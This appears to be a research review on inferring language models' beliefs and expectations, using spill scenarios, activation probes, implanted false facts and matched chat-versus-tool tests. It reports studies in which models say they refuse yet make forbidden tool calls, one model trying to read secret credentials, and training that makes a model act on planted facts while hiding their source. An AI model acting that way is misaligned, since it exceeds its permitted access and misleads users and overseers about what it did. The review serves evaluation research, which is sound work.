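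Even a successful prediction may not show exactly what the belief is. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and realises that his keycard is at home. His behaviour may fit a belief that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house. Similarly, a model's outputs might fit both "alarms work" and "somebody always notices a leak" until the analyst finds a task in which the two lead to different answers.

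### Impossible and improbable events

A model whose text probabilities follow its expectations about the world should give an impossible event a lower probability than a merely unusual one. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested this on 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, using pairs of sentences that differed in one word. In one sentence, a guest discovers the cure for a disease, which is unusual but possible. In the matching sentence, a medication discovers it, which is impossible, although "medication" is closer to the topic than "guest".

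In both English and Mandarin, when the impossible word was related to the topic and the possible word was not, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time. The models did better when the possible event was typical, such as a doctor discovering the cure, or when the impossible word was unrelated to the topic, such as "stamp". Larger models did no better on the first comparison, which was the hardest. In the Pythia family, whose models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on that comparison never rose above chance at any stage of training.

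The test was small, with 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs per comparison, and every impossible sentence had a lifeless thing doing something only a living thing can do. The test also does not show that the models lack the relevant knowledge. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately compared probabilities instead of asking questions, and a current chatbot would probably say that a medication cannot discover anything. They found that a sentence can be probable because its words fit the topic. Respirators and protective suits may therefore appear in spill accounts partly because those words are common in writing about spills.

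This is a greater concern for a schema's rare branches than for common steps such as the alarm. The models handled typical events fairly well, but when the events are unusual, the model may choose whichever one sounds most like a spill.

### Implanted beliefs

Tests of belief are hard to check because nobody knows in advance what a model believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by implanting false facts and then testing how deeply models held them. The 24 facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They implanted one fact at a time, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, editing specific parts of the network, and synthetic document finetuning. The last method trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with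 an equal number of ordinary web pages.

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues set tasks in which the fact mattered but was not mentioned. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, had it criticise a text containing the false fact, and had another model argue with it over four turns.

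The edited models did poorly throughout. The prompted models used the facts in related tasks but often stopped asserting them when challenged. The models trained on documents used the facts and usually kept asserting them under challenge, except for the most implausible ones. If Slocum and colleagues had tested only generality, the prompted models would have seemed to hold the beliefs too. An analyst who finds that an expectation about alarms carries over from stories to budgets should also check that it persists when the model is challenged.

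Some of the trained models were inconsistent across tasks. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when criticising a text that stated it. Under the operational definition, there is no single answer to whether this model believes the law, because the best prediction depends on the task. A spill schema could also vary by task. A model might include reliable alarms in every account of a spill, but list alarm failure as the main weakness when asked to review an emergency plan.

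Slocum and colleagues extended Qwen3-32B's reasoning to as many as 1,200 tokens, but this did little to dislodge the implanted facts. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early. Asking a model to think longer is therefore a weak test of an expectation. The scores also leave out ambiguous answers and refusals. On open questions about events after the end of the training data, the trained models declined to answer 20% of the time and the original model 50%, so the scores cover a different share of each model's answers.

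Training on documents alone changed how the models in these experiments wrote code and made estimates. This gives the argument from text to belief some support, because it suggests that texts and tasks can draw on the same expectations. But the experiments tested whether training documents change a model's beliefs, while schema recovery assumes that those beliefs shape what the model writes. A model may write documents that do not reflect what it believes. Slocum and colleagues also studied isolated facts, whereas a spill schema contains dozens of connected expectations.

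Sutradhar and Roger extended the method by training one model, based on Qwen3-8B, to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new false fact without citing the prompt as its source 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model invented supporting details and dismissed the true account as outdated. It abandoned the false fact under repeated contradiction more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

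In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. They warn that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without strengthening its belief in the fact. Behaviour alone cannot show whether the model believes the fact or has only stopped mentioning the prompt, so they examined its internal activations as well. They also found that models acted on false facts more often when the facts had a narrative style. A prompt that tells a story about a plant might therefore influence the accounts more than one that lists the same details.

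### Legal games that lead to illegal moves

An expectation that predicts a model's outputs in familiar situations may fail in unfamiliar ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such failures in chess, where the rules determine exactly what can happen next. They trained 24 small models on sequences of moves. If $W(s)$ is the set of legal moves after a sequence $s$, and $m(s)$ is the move the model chooses, the model is sound when

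$$m(s)\in W(s)$$

for every legal sequence $s$ after which the game can continue. On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

Balogh and Jelasity then had each model play black against a program designed to expose the model's mistakes. The program always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound. For most of them, at least one type of opponent provoked an illegal move in nearly all of the 1,000 games.

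One model, trained on 16 million games between people, seemed much more reliable. It made an illegal move in fewer than 40% of games against this program when the games began with moves from its training data, but in 86% when they began with 60 random legal moves. Against an opponent that played at random, the same change raised the rate from 11% to about half. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the model tends to steer towards familiar games and so seldom reaches the positions in which it would break the rules. Many of the models also became unreliable once a game exceeded 150 moves, the limit in their training data.

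Training on good games does little to teach a model to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, since both are rare in its data. Accounts of spills are similarly ambiguous. If an event appears in none of the 60, the model may treat it as impossible, or it may have learned that writers seldom mention it. These chess models had only 86 million parameters and one type of architecture, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The method is more useful here than the rates because it shows that a model can pass almost every ordinary test and still fail in carefully chosen situations.

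### What a stability test must vary

Before attributing a spill schema to the model instead of to the prompt, an analyst should vary the prompt, starting with small changes of wording. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models had to choose at random, with equal probability, from the words "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire". They favoured "up", but when the prompt listed the words in another order, they favoured "left" and "right". *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that larger models can reproduce a given distribution well but are also sensitive to superficial changes in the outcomes. The language of the request may also matter. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that a question and its translation mean the same to a model only if they lead to the same distribution of answers.

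| What to vary | Example for a spill | What a difference could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and language | "Leak" or "release"; English or Spanish | The schema depends on the phrasing |
| Genre and length | News story, logbook, inquiry report | The genre selects certain events, or the model has no settled expectation |
| Character | Operator, inspector or no role | The schema describes a role, or a belief created by the prompt |
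| Opening situation | An ordinary leak, or a leak during a flood | The model follows a familiar story |
| Challenge | The model criticises its own schema | The expectation is weak |
| Task | Maintenance budget, alarm program | The expectation is confined to accounts |

The document generator that Sutradhar and Roger used had six registers, such as journalistic and technical, three lengths, and four ways of treating the fact, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. These multiply to 72 combinations, so 20 spill accounts for each would come to 1,440.

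Some differences will arise by chance, so the analyst also needs a baseline. The analyst can get one by splitting the news stories into two random halves, recovering a schema from each, and measuring what percentage of ordered pairs of events the two schemas share. Suppose they share 80%. If a schema from an equally large sample of logbook entries shares 78% with one of the news schemas, genre makes little difference to the order of events, but if it shares 45%, genre makes a large difference.

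The analyst could also choose the openings adversarially, by searching for unusual but possible ones after which the model produces an impossible continuation. No complete set of rules describes how spills unfold, but some continuations are impossible. For example, an operator who has left the site cannot close a valve by hand, and an empty tank cannot keep leaking.

A schema that passes all these tests could still be wrong about real spills. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that a model's self-consistency was only loosely related to its agreement with human norms.

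Researchers have run parts of such a test. Gunjal and Durrett varied their questions, and Slocum and colleagues combined related tasks with challenges, though only for single facts. Neither study varied genre, character, opening and task together for an accident or an attack, so neither shows how much of a hazard schema would stay the same if all four changed.

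## Beliefs decoded from activations, compared with actions

Sutradhar and Roger examined their model's activations because its behaviour alone could not show whether it believed a fact. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. If activations reveal what a model expects to happen in a spill, an analyst can compare that expectation with each of the model's decisions.

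### What a probe shows

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a fact from a model's activations. Suppose an analyst gives a model 1,000 short descriptions of a storage tank, half of which imply a leak, and saves the activations at the last token of each. The analyst fits the probe on 800 descriptions and tests it on the other 200, leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe, the simplest sort, computes

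$$P(\text{leak}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, and the weights $w$ and constant $b$ are what the probe learns.

High accuracy on the 200 new descriptions shows that the activations contain information about leaks, unless the probe computed the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels, which it can only learn by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tend to be more selective than complex ones. The control suits properties of single words, but it is less clear how to apply it to a whole description of a tank.

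Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this information may be left over from earlier processing. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could decode the right count from some activations that did not affect the model's answer when changed, and could decode little from others that did. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends a stricter test, which is to decode a variable from the activations and then change it to see whether the output changes.

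### Whether an event could happen

Michaelov and colleagues found that models often give an impossible sentence a higher probability than an unusual one when the impossible sentence's words fit the topic. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Is This Just Fantasy?* whether models' activations separate impossible sentences from unusual ones more reliably than the probabilities do. They used four categories, which they illustrate with ways of chilling a drink: with ice (probable), with snow (improbable), with fire (impossible) and with yesterday (inconceivable).

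For each two categories, they took pairs of sentences that differ in little else, subtracted the activations of one sentence from those of the other, and averaged the differences:

$$\bar v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right).$$

The result is a direction in activation space. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along this direction. They found the directions with one dataset and tested them on three others, which included other kinds of impossibility, such as a person being born with wings.

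The study covered 11 models. In the five with at least two billion parameters, the directions on average did as well as sentence probabilities or better, sometimes by a wide margin. The directions also worked on misleading pairs from Michaelov and colleagues, such as research funded by a traveller or by a microscope, where sentence probabilities were systematically higher for the microscope. Results for the smaller models were mixed. A model might therefore write an impossible event into an account of a spill even though its activations mark the event as impossible.

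Lepori and colleagues then compared the activations with human judgements. They described each sentence by its position along three of the directions and fitted a regression to predict how many people would put it in each category, leaving out one sentence at a time for testing. These are some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B, with the estimated or actual share of people who call the event possible:

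| Someone is about to... | People | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The directions also did better than sentence probability across the full datasets. They gave the regression three numbers per sentence instead of one, but this does not explain the result, because three random directions did worse than these three. However, the regression's weights were fitted to people's answers, so the result shows that the activations contain enough information to predict human judgements, but does not show that the model makes those judgements.

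It is also unclear what the direction from improbable to impossible measures. It correlated with how likely people found an event, but also with how easily they could imagine it, whether the sentence made sense and whether it was grammatical. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) warns that such a signal may only mark statements that are hard to read in the ordinary way. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that the direction for plausibility in Qwen2.5-32B overlaps considerably with the one for logical validity.

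In a preliminary test of whether the directions affect output, Lepori and colleagues added them to the activations of two models as they generated text. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk", but with the direction for impossibility added, it produced "song" and "video game". Completions became more surprising in the expected order, from the direction for improbable events to the one for inconceivable events. The baseline was the model without steering, so part of the effect could come from disturbing the model.

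These findings concern single sentences. A schema for a spill also includes the order of events, and the study did not test whether a model has a similar signal for an evacuation that comes before the alarm.

### Measuring the gap

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* combines probes with a record of a model's actions. The model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, moved through a 9×9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal, and had to fetch the key before it could pass the door. At every step it received the whole grid as text, reasoned, and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 attempts, with 3,194 decisions in total. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move before reasoning.

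Probes read the agent's position and whether it had the key and the door was open. Together they give a probability $q(s)$ for every state $s$, which is the decoded belief. The researchers estimated the values by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to preferences. They looked for a value $g$ for each state such that moves to higher-valued states are the ones the agent tends to choose. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows from action $a$ in state $s$, the belief-action gap for the chosen action is

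$$R=\max_{a'}\sum_s q(s)\,g(T(s,a'))-\sum_s q(s)\,g(T(s,a)).$$

This is the value the agent gives up by not taking the action that is best under its decoded belief.

Suppose a controller has to decide whether to close a valve after an alarm. Its decoded belief is 70% that the leak is real and 30% that the alarm is false. With invented values for the outcomes, the two actions compare as follows:

| Action | Real leak (70%) | False alarm (30%) | Expected value |
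|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve | 10 | 4 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 |
| Keep running | 0 | 10 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |

If the controller keeps the plant running, the gap is 8.2 − 3.0 = 5.2. It is still 5.2 if the alarm turns out to be false, because the formula compares the action with the belief, not the facts. If the controller's belief in a real leak were below 37.5%, running would be the better choice and the gap would be zero.

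The researchers also calculated the value of perfect information, which is how much the agent would gain by learning the true state before acting. In the example, a controller that knew the true state could always get 10, so this value is 10 − 8.2 = 1.8. Adding it to the gap gives a total expected loss of 7.0.

### The smaller gap after reasoning

The average gap fell by more than 40% after reasoning, while the decoded beliefs became less precise:

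| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Exact position decoded | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Decoded position at most one cell off | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Possession of the key decoded | 100.0% | 89.5% |

The accuracy figures are for states the probes had not seen in training. On those states, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199, but the total loss fell only slightly, from 0.700 to 0.670.

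The researchers conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more certain. But a less certain belief can shrink the gap by itself. If the controller's belief in a real leak drops from 70% to 50%, closing the valve is worth 7 and running is worth 5, so the gap for running falls from 5.2 to 2. The value of perfect information rises from 1.8 to 3. Both numbers move in the same directions as in the study, although the controller's action and values have not changed. This may not be the whole explanation, since reasoning also changed the moves, but the averages do not rule it out.

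The values are a bigger problem, because they are inferred from the actions they are supposed to explain. If a faulty controller kept the plant running in every leak, the method would tend to mistake the fault for a preference for running, and the gap would be close to zero. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning. The values fitted before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of moves in new states, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves, while those fitted after reasoning predicted 45.2%. Some of the fall in the gap may therefore reflect a better fit.

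These averages come from one small model and one fixed layout, and the agent could see its position at every step. Decoding a position one cell away from the true one doesn't show that the model was wrong about where the agent was.

### Blocked moves and changed minds

Three illustrative cases show a gap between the model's answers and its actions without relying on inferred values. In each case, the agent moved towards a blocked cell, although the model correctly reported that the direction was blocked when the researchers asked about the same grid in a separate query. The query may have drawn out information that the model did not use in its decision, so the cases show that the model could identify the wall when asked, but not that it was representing the wall when it moved. The researchers picked these cases from failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the gap is.

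A larger analysis tracked the model's preferred move through its reasoning. At the median, this preference settled about halfway through. It changed often before that, but only 14 of 682 changes (2.1%) coincided with the model becoming right or wrong about any of six facts concerning the walls around it, the key and the door. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, the model had all six facts right throughout. These facts cover only the agent's immediate surroundings, so they would not reveal a mistake about the route to the key.

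The researchers then gave the model the grid from one decision and the reasoning from another. It put a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 on the move that went with the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 on the move that went with the grid. They also added a sentence that named the model's second-choice move as correct. The model switched to that move in every case where it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

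Changing the activations had much less effect. At a site where a probe could detect how decided the model was, pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

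The two sets of results are hard to compare, because the added sentence states the answer outright, while the edits to the activations are narrow. The researchers caution that the information could still play a causal role. The edits also left the decoded belief about position unchanged, so they do not test whether that belief guides the move. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in an earlier study of the same model, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. In preliminary tests, they replaced the model's activations with ones from grids in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, at the tokens for the grid or just before the move.

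Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's map of many grids and worked out the best moves on each map. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from a faulty map rather than a failure to act on it. Overall, though, the model's moves were right more often on the real grid (about 87%) than on the decoded map (82.5%), so the probes evidently missed part of what the model was using.

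### Games with known payoffs

In a game, the rules state what each outcome is worth, so researchers don't have to infer the model's values. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b play games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They used probes to decode each model's beliefs about what it could not see, such as an opponent's strategy or cards. In about 95% of games, the best action under the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play.

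This is stronger evidence of a gap between beliefs and actions than the grid world gives, but it may overstate how much information the models failed to use. Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes to predict the true hidden facts as accurately as possible, so a probe can rely on information that doesn't affect the model's choice. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt did not consistently improve the models' play, which suggests that the models have trouble turning a belief into a good move even when the belief is stated in the prompt.

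The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons. In the grid world, however, the model's reports about neighbouring walls were right in all 15 matched states, while the probes were sometimes wrong. This may be because walls are visible in the prompt, whereas an opponent's strategy has to be inferred. An analyst should use both methods, since neither is reliably better.

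### What a test with accidents would need

An accident test could borrow much of its design from a supply-chain simulation. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) made models manage an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, produced unreliable symptoms. Each week, the models had to write down what they thought was happening before they could place an order. All costs were fixed in advance. A reference program received the same observations, updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule and chose the cheapest action.

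Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 all identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. On a scale where 1 matches the reference program and 0 matches a simple rule that ignores the symptoms, their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Two did worse than the simple rule, although they identified the problems slightly faster than the other two. Some of their responses cost more than the losses they prevented. The comparison is not quite even, because the reference program had the simulation's exact probabilities and the models had only a description in words.

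In a test set in a chemical plant, the hidden state would be the size of the leak and the condition of the alarm and valves, and the symptoms would be pressure readings, smells and calls from staff. The test's designers would have to set penalties for a shutdown, a release and an injury beforehand and tell the model what they are. They would need many plant layouts, so that a probe could not succeed by learning a single layout. They should also fit the same kind of probe directly to the readings in the prompt, as Sobotka and colleagues did with the information in their games, because decoding the activations adds nothing if a probe on the readings works equally well.

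Deb and Krishnan's hidden problems run their course whatever the model does, but closing a valve can end a leak. The grid world's formula also takes the effect of each action as given. In an accident, a controller might leave the valve open because it expects the valve to jam, and the formula would count this as a failure to act on its beliefs. The calculation therefore has to include what the model expects each action to do:

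$$R=\max_{a'}\sum_{s,s'}q(s)\,p(s'\mid s,a')\,v(s')-\sum_{s,s'}q(s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $v$ is the stated value of an outcome, and $p$ is the model's expectation of what follows from an action. The analyst could estimate $p$ from a recovered schema by counting how often the model's accounts end in containment with the valve closed and with it open. If these estimates fit the model's choices no better than estimates from another model's accounts, the model's own schema has not helped predict what it does with the valve.

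## The same request answered in text and through tools

The valve calculation requires estimates of what the model believes and what it expects each action to do. A more direct check, which requires neither estimate, is to give a model the same request twice, once in an ordinary chat and once with tools, and compare what it writes with what it does.

A tool is a function that a developer lets the model use, such as one that closes a valve or looks up a record. The prompt describes each tool and the inputs it requires. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. A program reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. A tool call is also text, but it counts as an action because a program carries it out.

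Suppose a manager asks the model that runs the plant to silence the leak alarm until a delivery has left. In a chat without tools, the model can only agree or refuse. With a tool that controls the alarm, it can carry out the request. Unlike a prompt for a news story and one set in a control room, these two prompts contain the same request and differ only in how the model can respond. Matched tests like this are therefore the most direct check on whether a model's text predicts its actions. The main studies use harmful requests, where a refusal in text clearly predicts that the model will not make the forbidden call.

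### A refusal and a forbidden call in one conversation

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The scenarios covered pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each scenario, the model had four or five simulated tools, and a user tried to get it to misuse them, for example by retrieving confidential patient records. Some requests used known tricks for getting round safety training. There were three versions of the system prompt: one gave no safety advice, one told the model to check that actions were authorised and to explain any refusal, and one encouraged tool use.

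Under the safety prompt, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 conversations, about 5% of the runs, in which the model made a forbidden call but its final message refused the request and revealed no personal data. This happened with every model. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is a better measure of whether a refusal can be trusted. It ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 under the safety prompt, and reached 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals) under the prompt that encouraged tool use.

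In this study, the refusal and the tool calls came from the same conversation, and the model wrote its final message after the calls. It may therefore have fetched the patient records before declining to pass them on, and Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that some of the 219 cases may be like this. Refusing at that point still protects the patient to some extent, but if the model has already opened a valve, refusing afterwards is too late.

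In one infrastructure scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised in its written reasoning that the user was trying to manipulate it. It then reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and tried to read four secret credentials. If the written reasoning is a fair guide to why it made the calls, its expectation that a safeguard would stop an improper request contributed to the action. A schema recovered from this model's accounts might have contained that expectation, in the form of safeguards that always hold, but a single conversation can't show that schemas predict such behaviour.

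### Conditioned divergence

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested chat and tool use in separate conversations. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in sets of three: a plain chat request, a request with tools and ordinary wording, and one with tools and wording that put pressure on the model. Half of the sets (384) were harmful and half were harmless. Another model judged whether each chat reply was a refusal, and 20 fixed rules checked the tool calls for problems such as a request for protected health data or a missing approval. The tools did not run, so the tool-use results cover only the calls that the models wrote.

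The five models were open-weight, which means that anyone can download them, and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For each one, Gupta and colleagues calculated the conditioned divergence. This is the share of the requests refused in chat for which the model makes an unsafe call when it has tools:

$$D=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}.$$

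Suppose two plant controllers, P and Q, each receive 100 improper requests, such as the one to silence the alarm. The numbers are invented.

| Controller | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls among these | Not refused in chat | Unsafe calls among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Q | 60 | 15 | 40 | 10 |

P and Q both have a conditioned divergence of 15/60, or 25%. Dividing by the number of refusals stops a model from scoring well or badly just because it seldom refuses. But P's refusals are more informative than Q's. P makes an unsafe call on 25% of the requests it refused in chat and on 75% of the others. For Q, both figures are 25%, so whether it refuses a request in chat doesn't help predict whether it will make an unsafe call.

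Under ordinary tool prompts, Gupta and colleagues found conditioned divergences from 9.8% to 51.9%. The last column below follows from their other figures:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
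| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

All five models made unsafe tool calls less often on requests they had refused in chat than on those they had not, so the refusals had some predictive value. The difference was largest for Llama, which made unsafe calls less than half as often on requests it had refused. For Qwen and Command R, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. How often a model refused in chat was a poor guide to how well its refusals predicted its tool calls, since Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often.

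Command R's low divergence also offers limited reassurance, because a model that rarely uses its tools will rarely misuse them, whatever it says in chat. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and 40% of the harmless ones, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also used tools infrequently, making no tool call in 74% of conversations under the neutral prompt.

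The wording that applied pressure raised Qwen's divergence to 65.7% and Mistral's to 34.7%, but had little or no effect on the other three models. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered every model's divergence, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

### A signal that predicts more than it explains

Gupta and colleagues looked for a refusal signal in the models' activations to find out why refusals fail to carry over. They found a direction that separates harmful from harmless chat requests, using much the same method as Lepori and colleagues had used for impossible events. The strength of the signal is a request's position along this direction just before the model starts to reply.

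In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were present. In all five, requests that led to unsafe calls tended to have a weaker signal (AUC 0.76 to 0.86). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen request that led to an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing would give 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues then restored the signal to its strength in the matching chat request. This removed only 13–34% of the unsafe calls in four models, so a weak signal was not the whole explanation. It removed 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. In most cases where an unsafe call disappeared, the model made no call at all. Of the calls that remained, 80–96% were still unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it takes. Not acting is only sometimes safe, since a controller that stopped acting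 would leave the alarm on, as it should, but would also leave the valve open during a leak.

A model that makes an unsafe tool call may still recognise the request as harmful. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found evidence of this in eight open-weight models. A direction learned from chat prompts still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well when tools were present (AUC 0.76–0.91). But at the same level of this harm signal, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than without.

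Models can also recognise something and fail to act on it in harmless tasks. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) tested whether four models called a tool when they needed one to answer arithmetic and factual questions. Need and use did not match in up to 54.0% of cases, and probes traced most of the failures to the step between recognising the need and making the call.

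### Training on written refusals

If a model's text and tool calls share some causes, changing what it writes should sometimes change what it does. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this in a pilot with seven models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models had one tool, which fetched a web page. The training set contained no tool calls, only 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 ordinary instructions paired with answers.

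In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four runs are hard to interpret because one model also became less willing to fetch pages for harmless requests, two stopped fetching them altogether, and one kept repeating the same tool-call text. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same settings for all. Their result fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that training on documents can change how a model writes code, but it does not guarantee that another model trained on refusals will also refuse to act.

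The absence of a tool call can also mislead, because a model can give a harmful response without one. Before this training, Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, the lowest share of the seven models, but it gave a harmful response to 67.2% of them, mostly using information already in its weights.

### Wording, misfires and model size

The chat prompts in *Behavior Beyond Text* don't mention tools, while the tool prompts often name the one to use, so Gupta and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the gap to the tools alone. Rodríguez and colleagues addressed this by keeping each harmful request the same and changing the instructions around it in steps. Telling the models that they were autonomous agents with tools, without giving them any, changed their refusal rates by −2.4 to +8.2 percentage points. When the models could see the tools but were told to answer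 in prose, and nothing in the prompt urged them to use a tool, refusal fell by 6.4 to 38.9 points. When they were told to act, refusal was 15.5 to 84.4 points lower than in plain chat.

The tools themselves therefore seem to matter, but part of the drop could come from a change in how refusal was measured. Without tools, a judge model read the replies, whereas with tools, a program checked whether the model had called the relevant function.

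Automatic rules also make mistakes. Gupta and colleagues' rules flagged 1.4–3.4% of harmless runs with tools as unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules flagged 3.8% of harmless runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. Errors of a few percentage points could explain much of Command R's 9.8%, but not Qwen's 51.9%.

Misreading the text can also create an apparent gap. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents almost always carried out the decision they stated. A program that searched their free text for the decision overstated the inconsistency roughly tenfold, because it often picked up an option the agent had mentioned and rejected. Cartagena and Teixeira also identified refusals by their phrasing, but their text scores matched a judge model's 97.1% of the time.

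The two answers would sometimes differ even if the requests were identical. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) repeated identical requests and found that the agents' choice and order of tools had an average agreement of 0.87, but the details they filled in had only 0.69. Many of the safety rules depend on those details. An analyst should therefore also repeat the chat request several times, to see how often the model refuses once and complies another time even without tools.

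Most of these models are small by current standards, but the results for GPT-5.2 show that larger models have the problem too. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range, giving 30 models 108 harmful workplace requests in five languages. In 8.57% of the cases where a model made a tool call with some content, it made a harmful call and also refused or raised an ethical objection. This is a share of cases with tool calls, whereas conditioned divergence is a share of refusals, so the two can't be compared directly.

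The figure for Llama-4-Scout was 50.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no such calls, so they have no figure. Gemini also completed all 110 harmless tasks in a control test, so it was not just reluctant to use tools. These requests were plainer than many of Cartagena and Teixeira's, so the three models might do worse under more pressure. The 8.57% is also uncertain, because when one of the researchers checked 83 Portuguese cases, they confirmed only two thirds of those that the judge model had labelled as a refusal or objection with a harmful call.

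### From refusals to accounts of a spill

The divergence rates for refusals cannot be used to estimate how often a recovered schema would mislead an analyst. A refusal implies that the model will not do what was asked, whereas an account in which an operator silences an alarm does not imply anything about what the model itself would do. Schemas might mislead analysts more often than refusals do, because a story is further removed from the model's decision. They might also mislead less often, because training models to refuse in chat can produce refusals that have little connection with tool use, and a model's accounts of spills may depend less on such training.

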